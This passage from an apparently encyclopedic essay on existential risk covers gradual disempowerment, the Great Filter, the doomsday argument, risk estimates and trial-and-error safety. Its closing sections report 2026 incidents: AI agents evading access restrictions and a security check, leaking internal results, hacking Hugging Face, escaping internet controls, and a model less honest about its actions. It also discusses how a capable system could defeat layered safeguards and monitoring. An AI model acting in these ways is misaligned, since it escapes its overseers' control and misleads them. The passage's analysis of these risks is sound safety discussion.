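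Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom distinguishes losing ground from dying out. In the relative case, people might live comfortably on investments or government payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they could no longer afford basic needs.

When some resources are scarce, people whose share of the economy shrinks can also become poorer in absolute terms. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while people's total income rises from 60 to 200. They can buy more than three times as much of any good whose price has not changed. But if the price of land rises a hundredfold along with the economy, they can buy only a thirtieth as much land. Secure property rights would protect people who already owned land, but not those who had to rent it.

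| | Evolutionary whimper (2002) | Natural selection among AI systems (2023) | Gradual disempowerment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it begins | After humanity reaches posthumanity | As competing AI systems spread | As AI replaces human work and decisions |
| What competition changes | Which posthuman agents own most resources | Which AI systems spread | How far institutions depend on people |
| What people lose | Valued activities, and perhaps consciousness | Control over AI systems | Influence over the economy, culture and government |
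| Must traits pass from copy to copy? | Yes | Yes | No |

Gradual disempowerment may not be a whimper, because it can begin before posthumanity. Depending on what happened next, it could end as a crunch, a shriek or extinction. Building well-behaved machines would also do less to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if every AI system did what its designers intended, the designers would still face pressure to replace people.

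One reply is that institutions have survived harsh changes before. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even brutal regimes needed people to work for them and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. AI could remove that limit. Governments funded by oil are a rough comparison, because they too can raise revenue with a small workforce. Some are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on taxpayers' work, though Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country.

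*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, objects that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That combination is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could cause unrest, bring down governments or reduce the demand that pays for new AI systems. Any of these might slow progress and give people time to regain influence. But an interruption would not necessarily help them if a crisis made governments and companies rely even more on machines.

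Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The mechanism they describe is more immediate than Bostrom's and relies on less speculative technology, since it needs neither uploads nor space colonies. The claim that people could never regain power is much less certain than the claim that competition could reduce their influence.

### Hostile aliens

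The other whimper Bostrom names is conquest or destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization. He thought humanity was very unlikely to meet aliens soon, but that in the distant future hostile aliens with much better technology might conquer humanity's descendants, or alien physics experiments might set off a breakdown of the vacuum. He was content to leave the problem to future generations because nobody can do anything about it now.

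The two whimpers are more closely connected than this suggests. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that competition problems will arise again whenever civilizations from different planets meet. A singleton that had slowed its own growth to protect what people value might then face a rival that had not. Humanity can leave the defence to its descendants, but the founders of any singleton will have to decide how much growth to give up.

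## How probable is an existential disaster?

Bostrom called it "misguided" to set the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent and wrote that the best estimate "may be considerably higher", but he did not specify a time frame.

Bostrom's figure of 25 per cent has no date attached, which matters because even a low risk adds up over time. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, the chance of disaster would reach 25 per cent after about 2,900 years. At 0.1 per cent per century, it would take about 29,000 years. Someone who thinks the risk per century is low could therefore accept Bostrom's figure, provided the risk never ended. He probably meant something stronger, since he wrote that humankind might be approaching a critical phase and that the greatest risks over a couple of centuries or less come from advanced technology. But some of the disasters he calls whimpers would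 take far longer, and he did not exclude them from the total.

### Adding up the separate dangers

Bostrom's direct method finds the chance of success by subtracting the sum of the separate risks from one. Doing this well requires knowing, for example, how much harder it is to build a defence against self-copying robots than to build the robots, and whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom ranked the hazards but gave hardly any of them a probability, so readers cannot derive his 25 per cent figure by adding up the risks on his list.

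Subtracting the sum of the risks from 100 per cent also gives the wrong chance of success if the disasters are independent. Five independent risks of 6 per cent add up to 30 per cent, but the chance of avoiding all five is 0.94⁵, or about 73 per cent, so the combined risk is about 27 per cent. With five risks of 25 per cent, subtraction would give a success probability of minus 25 per cent. Adding the risks is correct only if the disasters are mutually exclusive, as they would be if each 6 per cent were the chance that a particular hazard is the one that ends humanity.

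Real hazards are probably not independent either. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that governments will fail to cooperate. If they fail, each of the five hazards has a 30 per cent chance of causing disaster; otherwise, all five are harmless. Each hazard still has a 6 per cent chance overall, but the combined risk is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 17 per cent. Hazards can also make one another worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a world recovering from nuclear war might lack the resources to deflect an asteroid. Anyone who assessed the asteroid risk assuming the rest of the world was in good order would miss this.

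### The Great Filter

Bostrom's indirect method starts from general features of the world, so it requires fewer guesses about future technology. One such feature is the Fermi paradox, the fact that we have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life although there are very many stars. Bostrom infers that at least one step between an Earth-like planet and a civilization that visibly colonizes space must be extremely improbable. Hanson had named this step the Great Filter. It may be behind us, but if it is ahead, perhaps almost every civilization destroys itself once it reaches a certain level of technology.

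Several steps in our past could be the Great Filter, including the first molecules that copied themselves, the appearance of complex cells and the origin of sexual reproduction. Bostrom suspects these steps because they took so long, but he warns that a slow step is not necessarily improbable. For example, organisms could benefit from breathing oxygen only after earlier organisms had released enough of it, which took hundreds of millions of years but was almost certain to happen eventually. He concludes that we cannot learn very much about our prospects from the Great Filter.

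He thought that finding independently evolved life on another planet would change this and be bad news. Suppose we think the filter is equally likely to be the origin of life, some later step in our past, or something in our future. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would nearly rule out the origin of life as the filter, and the chance that the filter lies ahead would rise from a third to a half. Finding animals would be worse, because it would also rule out many of the later steps in our past. *Papers by Nick Bostrom* lists a 2008 magazine article in which he explained why he hoped the search would find nothing.

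Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the lack of evidence for alien civilizations needs little explanation. People usually expect such civilizations because of the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins and the number of years a detectable civilization lasts. Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

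A simplified example shows why this is misleading. In it, the chance that a star has intelligent life is the product of nine factors, each of which might be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If each factor is set to its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is picked at random from its range, and this is repeated many times, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

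Scientists are far less certain about the origin of life than this example assumes. Using estimates that allow for this uncertainty, Sandberg and colleagues found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before considering that we have seen nobody else. Including that evidence raises the figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the observations used.

The lack of any sign of alien civilizations lowered their median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowered their median estimate of how long civilizations last by a factor of no more than about two. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. They also note that a future filter could explain the silence only if it destroyed nearly every civilization, since a galaxy that started with 10,000 civilizations would still have 100 if 99 per cent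 destroyed themselves.

Their result depends on how little we know about the past. They say it could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Discovering life elsewhere would remove much of that uncertainty, so Bostrom could still be right that such a discovery would be bad news.

### The doomsday argument

Leslie's estimate rested partly on the doomsday argument. Suppose that humanity will total either 200 billion people or 200 trillion. About 100 billion have already been born. If the total is 200 billion, everyone is among the first 200 billion, but if it is 200 trillion, only one person in a thousand is. Someone who began with a 5 per cent belief in the smaller total, and who thinks of herself as a random sample of all the people who will ever live, should revise it to

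0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 98 per cent.

Bostrom thought the Doomsday argument might be sound in theory but that our situation does not meet some of the conditions for applying it. He left the details to other works but mentioned the difficulty of choosing a reference class, the group from which we are supposed to be random samples. The class could include only *Homo sapiens*, every thinking being, or only people who can understand the argument, and each choice would lead to a different predicted end.

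A common reply is that a person is more likely to exist if there are more people. In the example, this would make the larger total a thousand times more probable at the start, which exactly cancels the effect of being born early and returns the probability of the smaller total to 5 per cent. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that this reply fails once we consider the different ways observers might be spread through the universe. It concludes that the risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2 per cent a year. At 0.2 per cent a year, the risk over a century would be about 18 per cent.

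Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, claims to defuse the doomsday argument with a version of the philosopher David Lewis's principle that people should usually match their confidence to the chances they know. If astronomers knew that an asteroid had a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, it would be strange for them to become 98 per cent confident that it would do so merely because few people had been born so far.

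A related argument starts from our importance instead of our birth order. If our generation will decide whether humanity survives, we are among the most important people who will ever live, which seems very unlikely in advance unless few people will come after us. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, shows that this argument avoids the crucial flaw in the original doomsday argument, though he thinks there is a way to resist its conclusion. The argument is especially awkward for Bostrom, who held that humanity might be entering a critical phase.

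These arguments are weak evidence for any particular figure. Philosophers still disagree about whether the method works, and small changes in its assumptions shift the answer from 5 per cent to 98 per cent.

### What our survival so far is worth

Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom shared Leslie's doubt that this record is reassuring, because survivors would look back on a similar record even if they had only been lucky.

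Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humans have survived to limit the plausible rate of extinction from natural causes. If that yearly rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had roughly a one in a million chance of surviving its 200,000 years, so they treat any higher rate as almost impossible. They consider the true rate likely to be below 1 in 87,000, or below 1 in 870,000 based on the survival of the whole genus *Homo*.

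Even the most cautious of these limits is only about 0.7 per cent per century. At that rate, natural hazards alone would take at least 4,000 years to produce Bostrom's 25 per cent risk, and at the limit from the longest record they would take about 250,000 years. Anyone who expects such a risk within a few centuries must therefore be relying on hazards that people create. Bostrom already thought these were the greatest, but said it was an open question whether indirect evidence supported him. The survival record partly answers that question, but it does not show how dangerous the new hazards are, because our ancestors never faced them.

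Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested Bostrom's worry about lucky survivors. They assumed that after humans appear, some further step, such as language or science, must occur before anyone can study the record. If this step happens by chance, the bias is small. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the step typically took a million. The few populations that reached the step before going extinct would have done so after about 1,000 years on average, so they would see a much shorter history behind them than we do. In the simplest model, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

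The bias can be severe if the step always takes a fixed time. If science could not appear until 200,000 years had passed, every scientist would look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, no matter how dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible because cultural and biological change nearly always involves some luck.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people systematically underestimate how often disasters that destroy observers occur, because no observer can find one in its own past. Tegmark and Bostrom had made the same point in 2005 in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, where they tried to avoid this bias by using the fact that the Earth formed rather late. If catastrophes often sterilized planets, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such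 events happen less than once in a billion years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias does not exist. Suppose a supervolcano erupts in one generation out of five, and half of all eruptions end life on Earth. On planets where life survives, only about one generation in nine will have seen an eruption, so survivors who trust their records will underestimate the danger. Ćirković and colleagues make the same point. But over 100 generations, life is about 120 times as likely to survive if eruptions happen in one generation out of nine as in one out of five, so survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. The two effects cancel, and the observed frequency is the best guide.

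The cancellation follows from the mathematics. If the chance of an eruption is p, the chance of surviving one is q, and n generations see k eruptions, all survived, the probability of that record is proportional to

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ.

The last term does not contain p, so we can ignore it when comparing values of p. The calculation is the same as for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses.

The remaining dispute is about whether a survivor may reason like someone tossing a coin. If a researcher looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are almost no evidence about the diet's effect, because she chose them for being old. If she had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Thomas thinks our survival is evidence in the way the second group's would be. He imagines a Martian who watches the Earth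 from safety and can learn from its survival, and he sees no good reason why people on the Earth cannot learn the same from the same facts.

If Thomas is right, Bostrom was wrong in 2002 to say that humanity's past survival gives no reason to expect its future survival. But the mistake would have little effect on his estimate of the total risk, because the dispute is mainly about natural hazards.

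### Dangers that make poor stories

Bostrom's last indirect argument is that people may find a scenario intuitively plausible because they have seen it in films. Few films show humankind suddenly dying out without warning, because that would not be entertaining. He suggested giving more weight to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones, and thought this might also raise the estimated total probability of an existential disaster.

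Correcting for bias might equally lower the estimated probability of an existential disaster. Machines that turn on their makers are a staple of fiction, and later estimates depend heavily on that scenario. Bostrom admitted that the evidence on how people judge ordinary risks was mixed. Most motorists think they are safer than the typical driver, but people also seem to overestimate the chance of widely reported dangers such as plane crashes. He cautioned against drawing conclusions about existential risk from either finding.

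### Later estimates

In 2013 Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he called these estimates highly subjective. Unlike the 2002 figure, this range has a time limit. Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century falls within the range. If the risk continued at that rate, the cumulative risk would reach 25 per cent after about 160 years.

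These figures do not all measure the same thing:

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | Five centuries | 30% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | Not stated | At least 25% |
| Survey of experts, 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19% |
| Range reported by Bostrom, 2013 | Existential catastrophe | This century | 10–20% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | The next century | About 17% |
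| Tournament, experts, 2023 | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2023 | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% |

The 19 per cent from the 2008 survey is for extinction alone, while Ord's estimate covers all existential catastrophes, so the survey figure is more pessimistic even though the numbers are close. Sandberg and Bostrom ran the survey, and Ord worked at the same Oxford institute, so the similar figures are weaker evidence than they would be if unconnected researchers had reached them separately.

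The tournament is the main exception to the agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute held it in 2022, published the results the next year, and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events. The percentages in the table are medians. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. Specialists know more about the hazards, but people who expect extinction are also more likely to study it. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and that skill may not help them predict events that have never happened.

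Much of the disagreement concerns artificial intelligence. Ord put the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten, more than half of his total. If the risks are independent and the true figure for AI is one in a hundred, his total falls from about 17 to about 8 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an online commentary, criticises Ord for not defining "unaligned" precisely. The term might cover only systems that are not trying to do what their operators want, or might include other failures.

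AI researchers are divided. In a survey of 2,778 of them that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent probability to AI causing extinction or something equally bad, depending on how the question was worded. That 13-point gap suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind.

### Whether the numbers carry information

ÓhÉigeartaigh says researchers must "fumble in the dark" because there are no earlier human extinctions to count. Some hazards are so rare that there is little evidence about them, some are new, and some involve several dangers acting together, which is even harder to assess. He considers it reasonable to regard Ord's figures as partly guesswork. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

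Ord says his numbers show only the right order of magnitude. That still leaves a wide range, almost all of it below his estimate, because a risk ten times smaller than one in six is under 2 per cent, but no risk can be ten times larger. The commentary on his estimates questions whether "one in six" still implies more precision than he can justify, and raises the possibility that the real risk is orders of magnitude lower.

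The usual reply is that people have to act on some estimate, whether or not they write it down. Suppose a programme costing £1 billion would slightly reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose also that a government counts all eight billion lives equally and normally pays up to £2 million to save one. If it refuses to fund the programme because of its cost, it is acting as though the programme would save fewer than 500 lives on average, which means reducing the risk by less than about 1 in 16 million. Stating the figure at least allows others to challenge it.

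A sceptic can accept this and still object to giving a single number, because readers tend to treat it as a measurement. A range would show the uncertainty better, and for some purposes it is enough. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent would be high enough for Bostrom to take the subject seriously.

Other decisions depend on whether the risk is 1 or 25 per cent. Suppose a technology has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity but would remove every other existential risk if it worked. Under maxipok, people should use it if the other risks add up to 25 per cent, but not if they add up to 1 per cent.

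## Can existential risks be managed by trial and error?

Bostrom argued that existential risks cannot be managed by trial and error, the usual approach of seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and doing better next time. He said society must instead foresee new dangers, prevent them and accept the moral and economic sacrifices this requires.

### From the final disaster to earlier mistakes

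The argument has four steps:

1. People manage most hazards by reacting to them.
2. Reacting works only if somebody survives the error and can still correct it.
3. An existential disaster leaves nobody in that position.
4. People therefore cannot manage existential risks by reacting, and must act beforehand.

The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The argument shows that nobody can learn from the final disaster, but people might still learn from smaller failures that come first. It also doesn't show that foresight will succeed where reaction fails, because nobody can take specific precautions against a danger that nobody has imagined.

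Bostrom did not want to ban everything that might be dangerous, and someone who accepts his argument can still approve most experiments. In a note, he accepted the part of the precautionary principle that requires people to act on their best estimate when they don't know whether something is risky. He thought that stronger versions, such as rules about who must prove that a new procedure is safe, can easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

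Bostrom added that people have no biological or cultural habits suited to existential risks, and that their fear is probably out of proportion to the danger because they have never seen such a disaster. But his own list of disasters people have learned to handle includes Chernobyl and Bhopal, accidents in the 1980s at a Soviet nuclear reactor and an Indian pesticide plant, when both industries were only decades old. People can evidently adapt to a new technology fairly quickly if its accidents leave survivors, so the newness of existential risks matters less than their finality. Some old habits are also still useful. He noted that the measures that contain ordinary epidemics, such as monitoring, stockpiles of medicine and rehearsed quarantines, would help against a pandemic that threatened the species.

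### Safety as a public good

Bostrom also argues that markets may supply too little protection from extinction because such protection is a global public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute.

Suppose a programme costs £10 billion and brings benefits worth £100 billion, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 1 per cent of the population would gain £1 billion, so it would not pay for the programme alone. If a hundred such countries paid £100 million each, each would come out £900 million ahead. But each would do better still by leaving the other 99 to pay. Future generations would also benefit, but they cannot contribute. Bostrom wanted an international institution to share the cost fairly or, if that proved impossible, at least to secure funding for roughly the right amount of protection.

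A public good can still attract some funding. If the benefits were £1 trillion, a country with 4 per cent of the population would gain £40 billion and could sensibly pay the whole £10 billion cost itself. This may help explain why the United States funds searches for asteroids that threaten everybody.

Even if people could learn by trial and error, the public-goods problem would discourage cautious experiments as well as foresight, because whoever runs a slow and careful trial bears the burden while everyone shares the lesson. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI complained of a similar problem. It had suspended training of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It proposed common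 standards so that companies taking more precautions would not fall behind. OpenAI has an obvious interest in slowing its rivals down, but the problem would exist even if it did not.

### What smaller failures can teach

Bostrom granted that some existential risks have milder versions. Small meteors, for example, help astronomers estimate how often large ones arrive. By his estimate and that of Willis and colleagues, 3 km bodies hit once every 10 million years, about 20 times less often than 1 km bodies. If the same ratio held for the next tripling in size, a 9 km asteroid would hit about once every 200 million years.

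This kind of inference works for asteroids because large and small ones obey the same physics and nobody aims them. Past influenza epidemics are a much poorer guide to an engineered virus, because its designer could choose features that defeat the usual defences.

People can also learn from near misses. American and Soviet leaders set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they exchanged messages. However, people may draw different lessons from the same near miss, with one general concluding that the safeguards worked and another that everyone was lucky.

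Engineers test components separately, and scientists use calculations and simulations to study events too dangerous to cause. Physicists correctly concluded that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but calculations can be badly wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen-bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. They could correct that mistake afterward, but nobody would have survived to correct an equally serious mistake about the atmosphere.

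Bostrom's claim that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" is too broad, because people can often learn about an existential risk from errors that are not existential. Those lessons may be useless, though, if the existential catastrophe happens in a different way.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Only a bang kills everyone who might learn from it. After a crunch, people might understand what had happened but lack the means to recover. Survivors of a collapse, for example, could know that their ancestors had burned the accessible coal and oil, and could try for centuries to build an industry without them but never succeed.

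In a shriek such as an unshakable world regime, people might agree that letting the regime form was a mistake but lack the power to remove it. Trial and error could still have helped earlier. People have learned a good deal about how dictatorships begin from living under many of them, and they could use that knowledge to prevent a permanent one.

An evolutionary whimper might be slow enough for people to notice it. In the earlier example of hobbyists and pure producers, the hobbyists' share of all holdings falls from 50 to about 45 per cent in the first 20 periods. Anyone keeping accounts would notice the decline long before the share reached 1 per cent. But noticing it would not be enough to stop it, because the producers would have to agree to a remedy and might already be beyond anyone's reach. Bostrom thought the only feasible way to avoid such a whimper may be to prevent the process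 from starting.

For three of the four classes, then, the difficulty is that survivors could study their mistake but not undo it. This makes the case for foresight more general, because it applies to any irreversible step. It also makes the case more modest, because people can experiment freely before such a step if they can recognize it.

### Wildavsky's case for taking risks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that taking risks generally makes life safer. He contrasted trial and error with what he called "trial without error", a policy of allowing nothing new until someone can show that it will do no harm.

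Wildavsky objects to trial without error because nobody can know the effects of a new thing without trying it. A society that demands proof of safety in advance will block some dangerous things, but it will also block the experiments that would have shown which things were safe and which existing dangers they could replace, so the old dangers will continue. Safety measures also use up wealth that people could have spent on better food, housing and medical care. *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulation should therefore save more people than it kills, and that many of the most expensive American regulations fail this test.

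Wildavsky's alternative was resilience, the ability to recover from errors and come back stronger. People acquire it by dealing with many different problems, so a society that has suppressed every small failure may cope badly with a large surprise. He also thought that reducing a risk in one place often moves it elsewhere, perhaps to people with no experience of it. Anticipation requires "a mode of control by a central mind", a phrase quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, and he doubted that any central authority could predict well enough to justify that control.

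A simple case shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a new drug would save 500 lives a year if it works, but has a one in ten chance of a fatal flaw. A small trial would kill ten people if the drug were flawed, so the expected number of deaths is one. Forbidding the trial would prevent that expected death but give up a nine in ten chance of saving 500 lives a year, an expected 450.

Now suppose that a flaw would kill all eight billion people alive. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,000, as many people as the drug would save in 16 years, and that leaves out everyone who might have been born later. Wildavsky's reasoning works when the worst result of a trial is small compared with what people gain from trying, which is not the case for existential risks.

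Wildavsky accepted that trial and error does not work for dangers from which there is no recovery. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner wrote that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover. *Searching for Safety* also allows that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore agree about what to do with an unrecoverable danger, but disagree about how common such dangers are and how readily people should believe someone who claims to have found one.

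Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Wildavsky (1979) denied in a letter called *Trial Without Error* that it refuted his thesis that avoiding all risk is the greatest risk. Mistakes and accidents, he wrote, show that risk is part of life. This was a reasonable reply about reactors, because the rest of the world could still improve the design after even the worst reactor accident. It would not answer Schell or Sagan, who feared a war that nobody could learn from.

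Wildavsky's warning about exceptions applies to Bostrom, who counted nuclear war as an existential risk as long as nobody could be sure humanity would survive it. If officials could stop a trial whenever they could not rule out catastrophe, they could stop almost anything, including every new particle accelerator. Bostrom's advice to act on the best estimate of the probability avoids this problem, but decisions then depend on estimates that are often little better than guesses.

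### Several chances to stop a disaster

A disaster usually has to get past several obstacles before it kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. The probability of extinction is

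P(extinction) = P(starts) × P(becomes global, if it starts) × P(reaches everyone, if it becomes global).

If the three probabilities are 20, 10 and 1 per cent, the chance of extinction is their product, 0.02 per cent. Halving any one of them halves that chance, even though it takes ten percentage points off the first and only half a point off the last. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore think it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers.

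This weakens the claim that a single error is fatal and shows where trial and error can work. Disease outbreaks start all the time, so health officials have plenty of experience with prevention and a fair amount with response. They have far less evidence about resilience, because few catastrophes have become global and none has killed everyone. Even surviving three global catastrophes of similar severity would be weak evidence that resilience is strong, because humanity would have a one in twenty chance of surviving all three if each carried a 63 per cent chance of extinction (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

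Some of Bostrom's hazards have only one layer of defence, which is prevention. Nobody could respond to a breakdown of the vacuum or shelter from it, so prevention would have to work every time. If we live in a simulation, the simulators could likewise switch it off in one step. Pandemics have all three layers (prevention, response and shelter), and people can practise using two of them.

### The dispute over artificial intelligence

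The disagreement about trial and error has become a practical one for companies that build advanced AI. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI defends iterative deployment, its term for releasing systems in steps and learning from their use. The company says it used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence. If that were so, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

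This is close to Wildavsky's position. OpenAI says it cannot predict all the problems from theory, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt. But it concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some future systems may be too risky to release widely even if they are useful. It would test those systems in secure settings or restrict them to trusted users.

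Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the post subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That standard would reverse the error Wildavsky complained about, which was requiring proof of safety before any trial. For an unprecedented system, there may be no proof of either safety or danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a position much closer to Bostrom's in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). If so, the first attempt to build a system that can defeat human control has to go right, because a failure would leave no one to try again.

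Asterisk's critical review *More Was Possible* traces much of the book's argument to a story that its authors' circle told between 2005 and 2008, in which a machine improves itself so suddenly that people have no time to react. If progress is gradual, developers get more practice on systems nearly as capable as the dangerous one. Evidence from a model 10 per cent weaker than the next is more useful than evidence from one ten times weaker.

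Gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty, however. Even in a smooth series of systems, one must be the first that could defeat its safeguards if it tried. The systems before it could not have succeeded, so they may have behaved well for reasons that don't apply to it. Gradual progress makes those earlier systems more similar to it, but the two sides disagree about whether they are similar enough to show how it will behave.

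### Warnings in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that people can learn from AI failures, but also that the learning can be incomplete. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. While employees were testing it in limited, monitored use, it did things that earlier tests had not predicted, such as getting around restrictions on outside access and publishing a result it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the failures they missed were minor. The company took this as support for iterative deployment, because no fixed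 set of tests can anticipate everything.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not learned enough from internal use to protect its research systems. It then paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training again. It also cancelled the release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding in tests that it was less honest about its actions and more inclined to exceed its authority than its predecessor.

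In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the cancellation but predicted that such warnings would keep coming. So far each one has led to real changes. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, and that it now thought frontier training should take place without live internet access. But a second escape in September, after weeks of work on containment, suggests that developers fix the weaknesses they have found more reliably than those they haven't. All of these errors were recoverable, so they are evidence that the company can learn from failures it notices and survives, but they provide no evidence about failures it misses or doesn't survive.

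OpenAI has moved some way towards requiring assurance in advance. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover this kind of training but not later use of the models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

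Engineers can write a convincing safety case for an aircraft largely because earlier aircraft crashed and investigators found out why. A safety case therefore depends on accumulated trial and error, even if it may look like the trial without error that Wildavsky condemned. For a system with new abilities, the record of trial and error is short, and even a well-structured safety case can rest on evidence from machines that differ from the new system in the respect that matters.

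Layers of safeguards raise the same problem. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four fail together only once in 10,000. But if there is a one in a hundred chance that the system has become capable enough to defeat all of them, the chance that all four fail is at least one in a hundred. Testing each safeguard on weaker systems would not reveal this shared weakness.

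### When each approach works

Wildavsky's trial-and-error approach is right for hazards whose failures stay small, can be noticed, and leave people able to correct their mistakes. These include most medicines, reactors and buildings, as well as ordinary epidemics. Demanding certainty about them would lead to deaths. Astronomers can learn enough about asteroids by observation, without experiments.

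Bostrom's approach is right when a single trial could be unrecoverable, as it might be with self-copying machines released into the environment, and when smaller failures either don't happen first or give a misleading picture of the danger. His warning against waiting for a danger to be demonstrated, which he also used to justify force, is strongest in these cases. Even then, there must be some reason to think the danger is real, because people can imagine a fatal flaw in anything.

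As AI improves, it could become a risk that can't be managed by trial and error. Developers can learn by trial and error as long as they can detect a system's failures and stop it. OpenAI relied on both abilities in 2026. In one of the cases it described in July, the model stated in its reasoning that it was evading a security check, which made the evasion easy to recognize. InfoCom reports that the company has found such monitoring harder as its models become more capable, and that it wants the first limit on their capabilities to depend on whether people can still monitor them. Such a limit would have to take effect while monitoring still worked, because afterwards developers might not know they had passed it.

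## Should the response include force, reordered technology and space settlement?

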